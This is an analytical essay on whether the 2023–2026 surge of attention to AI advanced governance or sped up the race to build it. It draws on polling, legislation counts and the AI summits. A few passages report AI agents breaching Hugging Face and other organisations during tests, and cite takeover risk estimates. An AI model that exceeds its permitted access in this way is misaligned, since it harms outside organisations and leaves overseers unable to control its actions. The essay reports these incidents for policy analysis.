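# Did the 2023–2026 surge of attention to AI do more for governance or for acceleration?

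## What is being compared, and why the answer is disputed

Between the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) became a leading subject for governments, investors and the public. Two sets of events accompanied this attention surge. The first set began with government action on AI safety and rules. Governments met at a series of AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain and the United States opened public institutes to test AI models: the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). The European Union and some US states wrote the first binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the second set of events, technology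 companies raised their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to record levels to buy compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The US government also adopted race policy, meaning policy that a government justifies by the need to reach advanced AI before a rival state.

The question is whether the surge improved AI governance more than it brought dangerous capability forward, compared with a world in which AI had drawn less attention. A governance gain here is a rule, institution or practice that lets people outside a developer see, check or limit what it does, such as a law that makes a company publish its safety tests. A company's private resolve to be careful does not count. Acceleration is how much earlier a level of AI capability arrives than it otherwise would. If a model that would have appeared in December appears in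 June of the same year, the acceleration is six months.

Both halves of the question depend on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the surge of attention. Companies would have built some data centres and legislators would have written some rules anyway. The attributable share of an outcome is the fraction of it, from 0 to 1, that would be missing in the baseline. Suppose companies spent $100 billion and would have spent $70 billion without the surge. The attributable share would then be 0.3. Durability is the fraction of an outcome's effect expected to last until the date that matters. If a legislature repeals a law before the first really dangerous model appears, the law's durability is close to zero.

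A few dates recur throughout the dispute:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter. As Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records, it asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) closes with the argument that society has paused other potentially catastrophic technologies before.
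- May 2023: leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents as a historic coalition.
- Mid-2026: a public letter asks the field to prepare to "pace the frontier", that is, to control how fast the most capable models advance. OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes many people growing far more alarmed as the details came out.

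### How a warning can speed up a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for the worry a decade before ChatGPT. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he catalogued the ways true information can do harm. Some harm comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and some from a general idea. Just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the risk someone creates just by drawing attention to an idea or fact that is already available.

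Bostrom's example is biological attack. A person who wants to cause mass harm must search through countless possible methods. If a government concentrates its public discussion on defence against viruses, that person learns that viral weapons look more promising than chemical weapons or conventional explosives, which shortens the search. The more accurately the defenders identify their worst weakness, the more their conclusions help an attacker. Bostrom added that an idea already in the public domain can do further harm, since each new discussion raises its salience (how prominent it is to the public or decision-makers). He had no easy remedy, because clumsy attempts at suppression tend to draw attention to the secret's value. He allowed that efforts to study existential risk might do more harm than good, though he preferred to believe that on balance they would help.

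In the AI case, harm could result without anyone wanting it. Writers had discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, long before 2022. An investor or a defence official who had ignored the idea might hear serious people compare it to nuclear weapons and conclude that it is worth having first. Bostrom's paper also describes a version of the race that could follow, in a passage on military research. If a rival soon copies each new generation of weapon, a leading country that hurries gains no extra lead and only moves both countries faster towards more destructive wars.

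Warnings about AI can lead to a race, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts two frames. In the "caution" frame, the danger is moving too fast, because AI systems could end up with aims of their own and defeat humanity, or states could race one another into a disaster, and everybody would lose, including whoever was ahead. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops advanced AI first, because that country or company will make the important decisions afterwards. The two frames often recommend opposite actions. People in the competition frame tend to favour speed and a harder line towards rivals, both of which people in the caution frame want to avoid.

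Karnofsky feared that people would focus on competition by default. People find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an impersonal accident, and they are overconfident about which side is good. Working to speed up a favoured laboratory also pays well. Falling behind a hostile country is also easier to fear than a machine with the wrong objectives, which still sounds like fiction to many people.

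A later essay, Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, illustrates this with a story. You want to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within your lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be a catastrophe. You start with AI's power, because your friend won't care about the catastrophe without first believing in that power. The first claim is also easier to understand. Your friend accepts it, misses the second, and sets out to make sure the right people build AI first. Karnofsky thought officials were especially prone to this, above all in national security, where he saw a preoccupation with staying ahead of other countries and less interest in dangers that threaten every country at once.

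He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant instances, but that he should not give examples. The best-known description of the mechanism therefore rests on testimony that nobody else can check, and one has to look for evidence of it in what governments and investors did. In a footnote, he rejects the claim that awareness-raising had so far done net harm. Without it, he thinks, there would perhaps be more time before dangerous AI but almost nobody working on the danger, which he considers worse. His advice is about what warnings should say, since a listener who understands that an AI could turn on the people who built it has much less reason to want to build it first.

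### How attention produces rules

The case for the other side starts from the fact that rules that cost powerful companies money seldom pass while few voters are watching, because the companies always watch. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, and his *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." A discussion of his book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes what changes when a dull technical matter becomes a public one, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest did after the energy company Enron collapsed. Parties and legislative committees take an interest, journalists have reason to learn the details, and voters demand solutions that business may dislike.

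Culpepper later studied corporate scandals with Taeku Lee, and they discuss their book with Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. They surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries and showed some of them real news stories about corporate misconduct. Those who read the stories became more favourable to regulating companies, fairly consistently across industries and countries. Culpepper and Lee use cases to illustrate how opinion becomes law. In 2010, Republican senators were holding up the Dodd-Frank bill on financial reform. Senator Carl Levin then obtained internal emails from the bank Goldman Sachs, in which staff spoke with contempt of a product they were selling to clients, and questioned the bank's executives about them at a public hearing. The opposition gave way within days. Culpepper says the senators still disliked the bill but did not want to defend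 Goldman Sachs on television.

The same case shows why durability needs its own entry. In 2018 Congress loosened the law for a group of smaller banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Culpepper expects this pattern in general, with organised business gradually weakening the burst of rules that follows a scandal.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that when AI has low public salience, policy is left to elites and institutions, and that in the United States in 2025 this meant policy that favoured the industry and acceleration. They want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in this conclusion. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* warns those who resist regulation for the sake of competitiveness that political pressure builds the longer they defer serious rules. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay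 by the head of the think tank CeSIA, responds to the fear that raising awareness will backfire. It argues that awareness leads to racing mainly when advocates have nothing specific to ask for, and that by 2026 they had many specific requests.

There are reasons to doubt that this works for AI as it did for banks. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, will never pass without public pressure. But he thinks high salience ties AI policy to whatever voters are angry about that year, and that rules for frontier models need a precision that angry politics does not produce. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected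 direction but made them less willing to take political action. They were about AI's economic effects, so the result may not apply to warnings about catastrophe, but it is evidence against assuming that more talk about AI puts more pressure on legislators.

Both mechanisms can operate at once, but they need audiences of very different sizes. A race can start when a handful of founders, investors and security officials become convinced that AGI matters, whereas a costly law usually needs a majority of legislators who expect voters to notice. Attention that reaches only the powerful would therefore tend to produce acceleration first and rules later, if at all. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public in five countries still ranked AI low among its concerns in mid-2025, despite the headlines.

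### Which attention

Much of the disagreement about the surge comes from people answering different questions. "Attention to AI" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own baseline.

The widest account covers all attention to AI, including interest in chatbots as products, and compares it with a world in which ChatGPT and its successors caused much less stir. The effects on both governance and acceleration are large, but many of them come from releasing a product that people wanted. ChatGPT also earned money and served as a working demonstration, a category Bostrom places under idea hazards. Spending on AI also drives attention to it. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, expects the political salience of AI to grow until it matches the scale of the investment.

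A narrower account counts only "AGI-stakes attention", or attention to the claim that AGI would decide power, wealth or survival. It compares the surge with a world in which people still use chatbots and companies still sell them, but fewer ministers, investors and voters believe the stakes are that high. Warnings of extinction count as this kind of attention, as does *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A critic in *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes the essay as a revival of the Cold War, with power as a prize for the free world to win. Aschenbrenner and the signatories of the extinction statement agreed that the stakes were enormous but drew very different lessons.

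The narrowest comparison is with a world in which certain people did not choose to raise the alarm. In that world ChatGPT exists and Aschenbrenner may still write his essay, but there is no pause letter and no extinction statement. The alarm was deliberate. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023) expresses the hope that its one-sentence statement would open up discussion of AI's most severe risks. The difference this made could be small. A commenter under *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful* thought that individual words mattered little compared with the sudden existence of ChatGPT, and worried more about the side effects of a badly designed pause law than about the campaign for one.

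The three accounts are easy to confuse. A commenter under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* notes that ChatGPT drew billions into AI research from people who would never otherwise have looked at it, then concludes a few lines later that the AI safety community created the race to AGI. The commenter has moved from the widest account, which includes those billions, to the narrowest, which is the one relevant to blaming the safety community. The part of the charge that holds up best is that people worried about AI founded some of the leading laboratories. But OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, before the surge, so both belong to the baseline in all three accounts.

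What follows mainly uses the AGI-stakes account of attention, for two reasons. Karnofsky's mechanism operates whenever someone comes to believe in the stakes, regardless of who persuaded them, and the most expensive safety rules make little sense to a legislator who doesn't believe in those stakes. The other two accounts appear where they would change the answer.

### Months on one side, rules on the other

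Even people who agree on the baseline may disagree about the total. Acceleration can be measured in months, but governance gains have no natural unit, so comparing them requires estimating how much risk each removes. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports one attempt, by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if each company has only around ten people working to implement safety measures, which is roughly the situation in 2026. Under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7%. He has since said the reduction would be smaller. If figures like these are roughly right, a modest law is worth a great deal if it makes such an agreement more likely, but not much otherwise, and each month of acceleration leaves less time to reach one.

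People disagree about whether acceleration is good or bad. Some want advanced AI sooner because they expect new medicines and economic growth, or because they trust particular developers and want them ahead. Cold Takes connects the competitive version of this view to the belief that it will be easy to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, or that the whole problem is a confusion. Anyone who holds such a view should count acceleration as a benefit, adding the months of faster progress that a more cautious reader would subtract. For those who care only about which country leads, those months matter only if the rival did not gain the same number.

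## Measuring attention and testing what it caused

Judging what the surge of attention caused requires knowing when attention rose, by how much and among whom. Our World in Data, a research site that tracks long-run trends, warns that comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. A few series repeat the same question or count over several years, but most of them track AI as a product or as a threat to jobs. Only one of the polls comes close to measuring AGI-stakes attention.

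### What the polls and counts track

Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest wave, which covered 3,488 people in June 2026. Someone can answer "concerned" because of job losses, homework or customer-service chatbots without ever having thought about AGI.

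The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, a question closer to the stakes of AGI. It polled 20,810 US adults in April 2023, 1,989 people that November (YouGov, 2023), and 1,110 at the end of 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs). YouGov (2025) provides two more readings.

Two editions of an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) measure legislatures' attention to AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress.

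For companies, the data firm FactSet searches the transcripts of earnings calls, in which the large firms of the S&P 500 index discuss their results with investors, and counts the calls that cite "AI". Its count for early 2023 is in Butters (2023), and later counts are in FactSet (2025) and Butters (2026), *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*. The table uses the first quarter of each year.

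| Series | Mainly tracks | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Products, jobs | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | AGI stakes | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Mentions in 75 legislatures (Stanford HAI) | All AI topics | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |
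| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress (Stanford HAI) | All AI topics | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| S&P 500 first-quarter calls citing "AI" (FactSet) | Products, markets | – | 110 | 214 | 210 | 337 |

The two polls show different trends. Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, and the total has barely moved since, although concern among adults under 30 kept rising, from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Worry about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then regained most of that loss. With samples of one or two thousand, a three-point change may be noise, but a ten-point change is too large for that. Pew's total is therefore a poor measure of AGI-stakes attention, because it shows neither the fall nor the recovery.

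YouGov's question measures concern, which is a poor guide to what people believe will happen, because they can be very concerned about a terrible outcome they consider very unlikely. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, so that figure can't be added to the AI series.

Other repeated polls focus on work and business. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year but was still above its level in 2023 and 2024, so this trust grew during part of the period when worry about AI was supposed to be high.

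Earnings calls show even less about AGI. Executives mention AI to sell products and reassure shareholders, and by early 2026 they mentioned it on 68% of calls. The rise was uneven. FactSet (2023) reported that the number of calls mentioning AI fell from 180 to 152 between the second and third quarters of 2023. The count then stayed a little above 200 until 2025, when it rose sharply, reaching 306 in the third quarter according to Fortune (2025). Even the anxious mentions concern profits. Bloomberg's *AI disruption is dominating conference calls as investors dump stocks* (2026) describes a property company whose shares fell 20% in two days after its chief executive said AI might eventually reduce demand for offices. FactSet also counts past quarters using the index's current members, so a company that joined because AI had made it valuable adds to the earlier totals too.

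Search volume is useful mainly for dating a surge. Google Trends sets the busiest moment in each series to 100, so a new high shrinks every earlier peak on the chart. A search for "ChatGPT" may come from a student trying to open the chatbot or a voter who has just read about the risk of extinction from AI, and the total doesn't separate them.

Counts from legislatures combine attention to many different AI subjects. Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses by subject, and its list is led by general AI governance (113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025) and national security (74), with no category for catastrophic risk. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a blog post, measures attention to AGI more directly by using an AI model to score the public statements of members of Congress. It counts roughly 20 members as taking AGI seriously. The scoring found no substantial statements about AI from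 151 others, and most members who did discuss AI were thinking about relations with China. An AI model's scoring of scattered quotations is rough evidence, but the count of 20 would have to be too low by a large factor to change the conclusion that few members take AGI seriously.

More hearings can also mean that legislators hear more from the companies they might regulate. Industry supplied 13% of the witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the one that began in 2025. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

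### The second wave of 2026

Attention to the stakes of AGI rose again in the summer of 2026. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for preparation, whereas the 2023 letter had called for an immediate pause. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

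Both documents stemmed from a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. At the end of July, after the break-in at Hugging Face that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were floating proposals by September, amid concern that developers were losing control of their models.

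None of the series in the table covers the second wave. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, and FactSet's search ended on 11 June. For now, claims about what that wave has caused must rely on documents and testimony about who persuaded whom.

### Why attention becomes law only sometimes

Heavy attention often fades without producing a law. *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental politics by the economist Anthony Downs, introduced the "issue-attention cycle" to explain why. A problem exists for years while only specialists care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a determined effort to solve it. As they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they lose interest, and the issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs added that the agencies and programmes founded during the alarm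 usually outlast it and continue to have some effect.

Americans' worry about extinction followed this pattern for its first two years, peaking in spring 2023 and reaching a low at the end of 2024. Worry rose again in 2025, which fits the pattern less well. Downs was describing problems that most people don't suffer from directly and that stop being exciting. But AI companies renew the excitement whenever they release a better model, and a growing majority of Americans expect AI to take jobs. The cycle's most useful prediction here is that a government has a better chance of founding a new institution during the alarm than two years later, when people know what it would cost.

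The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why some alarms produce laws and others don't. In his account, a problem that officials recognise, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood develop largely independently. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been waiting with a proposal try to get it adopted before the window closes. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs.

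The European Union already had a draft AI law when ChatGPT arrived, so the new attention could help an existing proposal. The US Congress heard 131 witnesses in 2023 without agreeing on a comparable bill, and Stanford HAI still describes the country as lacking comprehensive federal AI legislation. Attention can also help proposals against regulation, and opponents of regulation had a text ready too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the renewed attention of 2025 as more grounded and durable than that of spring 2023, but acknowledged that Congress seemed about to pursue a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Senate removed the moratorium from a spending bill that July, so in this case attention to AI coincided with the states narrowly avoiding a moratorium and gaining no new federal protection. This gives some support to the argument that awareness of AI leads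 to racing when the people raising it have no specific request.

### The timing test

Four tests can help separate what attention caused from what merely came after it. They are whether the outcome began before the attention did, whether a chain of people and documents links the two, whether similar places with less attention acted differently, and whether an existing trend changed.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. The table below counts time from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The dates for the federal order, the European model rules and California's law come from Stanford HAI.

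| Outcome | Date | Distance from ChatGPT | What the timing allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the EU AI Act | April 2021 | 19 months before | The surge did not start it, but could have changed it |
| First broad US controls on advanced chips for China | October 2022 | 1 month before | Belongs to the baseline; later changes need their own test |
| First safety institutes, in Britain and the United States | November 2023 | 12 months after | The surge is a possible cause |
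| US order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI" | January 2025 | 26 months after | Possible, but a change of president is a rival explanation |
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 months after | Possible for the content, since the Act itself came earlier |
| California's law on frontier models | September 2025 | 34 months after | Possible |
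| New York's law on frontier models | December 2025 | 37 months after | Possible |

The test rules out counting the whole EU AI Act as a governance gain from the surge. It also rules out blaming the surge for the first chip controls, which are among the clearest early signs of American race policy.

However, a starting date can hide what happened later. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the chapter on the most capable general-purpose models, which negotiators wrote in 2023, when ChatGPT was constantly in the news. Dating the Act by its proposal would credit none of that chapter to the surge, and dating it by its final text would credit the surge with provisions that were already there. It makes more sense to date each provision separately, and to do the same for the chip controls, which successive governments revised.

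The test also assumes that attention has one starting date. A few officials may have taken AGI seriously well before the public heard of it, and Karnofsky's mechanism requires only a few. If such officials helped write the October 2022 controls, then belief in AGI's importance contributed to them even though the surge did not. A policy's coming after the surge is also weak evidence that the surge caused it. The American order of January 2025 came more than two years after the surge began but only three days after the new president's inauguration.

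### Tracing, comparing and extrapolating

Tracing a chain means showing that a particular person encountered the argument, accepted it and did something that produced the outcome, preferably with documents for each step. Senator Levin's hearing on Goldman Sachs is a good example because the chain is short.

Part of such a chain for race policy appears in U.S. Congress (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing held by a House committee on competition with China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and explained that the machines were a form of AGI. He immediately added that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that Congress must not let this happen. This closely resembles Karnofsky's story about the friend who hears a warning and concludes that the right side must win.

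The statement is still only part of a causal chain. A member of a committee on China would probably have asked for action against China whatever the film clip was about, and the statement doesn't show that any vote changed. Tracing goes wrong most often when it relies on people's own accounts. Campaigners overstate their influence because their funders want results. Politicians justify decisions with whatever argument is fashionable, and the private conversations that persuaded them leave no written record, so the method tends to credit the people who write things down.

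Comparing American states avoids some of these problems. By Stanford HAI's count, California enacted 62 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, while Missouri and Rhode Island enacted none. But people in Missouri saw much the same headlines as people in California. If attention was nearly equal, the difference in laws must come from something else, such as the wealth of California's technology industry or the habits of its legislature. The comparison shows that attention isn't enough to produce a law, though not that the laws would have passed without it. Under the same national attention, Montana passed a law protecting the right to own and use computing power, which limits what the state may restrict.

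Company data allow a sharper comparison. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measured how positively each listed American firm talked about AI on its earnings calls, by subtracting negative words from positive ones in sentences about AI and adjusting for the length of the call. The share of firms above a fixed threshold of enthusiasm rose from almost none in 2016 to nearly 25% in late 2025. Yet among these enthusiastic firms, only the very largest raised their investment much. They contributed 10 percentage points of the group's 11% growth in physical capital in 2025. If enthusiasm alone caused investment, the smaller enthusiastic firms should have raised theirs too.

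Even this comparison can understate the effect of attention, because the effect can spread to the "untreated" group. The economists suggest that smaller firms' demand for AI services is one reason the giants build data centres, so a small company's enthusiasm for AI may cause investment that appears in Amazon's accounts. Effects also spread between countries, since legislators can copy a law passed elsewhere.

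The last test projects an existing trend and measures how far events departed from it. Witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, or about 29% a year. At that rate, Congress would have heard about 39 witnesses in 2025. It heard 102, which is 63 more than projected, so the share attributable to the surge is 0.62. A straight line through the same two points projects 26 witnesses for 2025, which raises the share to 0.75. The result therefore depends on the choice of curve, and the data don't show which curve is right. Both shares also include the effects of everything else that changed after 2022, including a new Congress and better models.

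Counts of government actions can change while governance stays the same or is rolled back. Stanford HAI recorded 25 AI-related federal regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The 2025 total includes the January order that directed agencies to suspend or withdraw actions taken under the previous president's AI safety order, so the similar totals for 2024 and 2025 hide a reversal of policy.

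### When better models drive everything

All four tests share a weakness. Attention, rules and investment can all increase because of a common cause, such as an improvement in AI models, even if attention has no effect on the other two. Suppose a company releases a much better model, and investors spend an extra $30 billion because customers want to buy it. In the same month, investors add another $5 billion after reading a famous new essay about AGI. An observer who sees attention and spending rise together attributes all $35 billion to attention. On the AGI-stakes account, the share of the increase that attention actually caused is 5 divided by 35, or about 0.14.

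The obvious remedy is to look at moments when attention changed but the technology didn't. Letters, essays and scandals should provide such moments, but they tend to follow new models. The pause letter appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, so YouGov's April 2023 poll can't separate their effects.

The opposite case, when models kept improving but attention sagged, may be more informative. Between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, worry about extinction fell and mentions of AI on earnings calls levelled off, but the effects did not. Stanford HAI reported that US states enacted 49 AI-related laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Investment by AI-enthusiastic firms had grown more slowly than that of other firms in 2023, but then began to grow faster.

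Two explanations fit these facts. The results of 2024 could be the delayed effect of the alarm of 2023, since legislatures and builders are slow. Or the models themselves could have caused them, through products that people bought and harms that legislators could see. Delay is quite plausible for laws, which often need more than one session to pass. For investment, the second explanation has more support, because the San Francisco Fed found that the largest investors explained their spending by demand from cloud customers. That is still weak evidence about motives, since a chief executive who feared losing a race to AGI would have good reason to tell shareholders about customers instead.

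The 2026 incidents pose the same difficulty in a harder form. A break-in by AI agents shows both that the agents are dangerous and how capable they are, so it may frighten a senator and impress an investor. Amodei's essay and the proposals in Congress all came after the incidents and could have been responses to them. If one of the proposals becomes law, that alone won't show that the essay contributed. Drafts dated before the essay would be evidence against its influence, and so would legislators justifying their bills by the break-ins without mentioning pacing.

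## AI summits and the promises made at them

Governments held four AI summits in 27 months. The first came within a year of ChatGPT's release and a few months before the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act, so the summits are among the earliest major governance efforts of the period.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Some published safety policies beforehand, at British urging |
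| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | 16 companies, later 20, undertook to publish a framework for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

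### Bletchley Park and the warnings of 2023

At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", in the words of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and losing control of systems that do not do what people intend. They promised little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies at home, with each country free to choose its own approach.

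The countries at Bletchley also agreed on when to meet again. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported plans for a second summit in South Korea within six months and another in France about a year later. These dates mattered because officials could use the later summits as deadlines for companies. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers listed two other results: a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the British safety institute.

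The warnings of spring 2023 may have caused some of this, and the timing fits. In late March, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper that promised light-touch regulation and no new regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later, and Sunak responded publicly that his government was looking at it very carefully. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the announcement of the summit to 7 June, eight days after the statement.

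In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement as a reason to take the danger seriously, then told listeners that they need not lose sleep over it and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Some of the people behind the warnings also did the work that followed. Bengio had signed the pause letter. David Krueger, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), initiated the extinction statement and became a founding research director at the British institute.

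This sequence of events is better evidence than most claims about attention have, but the timing weakens it. Eight days is very little time to plan an international summit and win American support for it, so officials had probably started before the statement appeared. The company heads had spoken with Sunak a week before the statement, and he had his own reason to host a summit, which gave Britain a role in technology policy outside the EU. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had agreed in Hiroshima that May to start talks on generative AI. Those talks are a useful comparison because the G7 governments had seen the same headlines, yet the talks produced a code of conduct for developers that did not centre on catastrophe.

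Some large international meeting on AI would therefore probably have happened by 2024 anyway. A summit about catastrophic risk, with China attending, seems much less likely if people had not told Sunak that AI could be catastrophic. A reasonable guess is that attention to the stakes of AGI deserves about 70% of the credit for Bletchley's agenda, and half or less of the credit for the summit happening at all. The public letters alone deserve a smaller share, because the company heads could make the same case in private.

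### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific thing that any of the summits produced. UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the 16 original signatories, which included Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, as well as the leading American companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each company undertook to:

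- set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- check whether its models had crossed a threshold, and how close they were;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risk below the thresholds, including security for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
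- publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France.

The companies kept the important decisions for themselves. Each would choose its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive information. Nobody would penalise a company that broke its commitments. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

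Governments had meant to do part of this work themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes governments' ambition to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers in time for the French summit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed experts and consulted the public on thresholds, and it discusses both exercises in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. But governments agreed on no common thresholds in Paris, and each company kept setting its own.

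### Who kept the promise

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks by the Seoul summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks that September, the fourth from Magic, a small company. An early list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows frameworks from 11 of the then 20 signatories, counting a draft from xAI. Ten of those 11 were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other six, IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not really address severe risks from frontier models, and Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework.

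The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that ten of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published documents. ITU breaks the group's findings down into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

The deadline seems to have had an effect. The number of frameworks roughly tripled between September 2024 and March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine more policies than its earlier analysis had covered. Some of the new frameworks appeared in the week of the Paris summit. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, published none. This comparison somewhat overstates Seoul's effect, because a company willing to write a framework is also more willing to sign a promise to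 write one.

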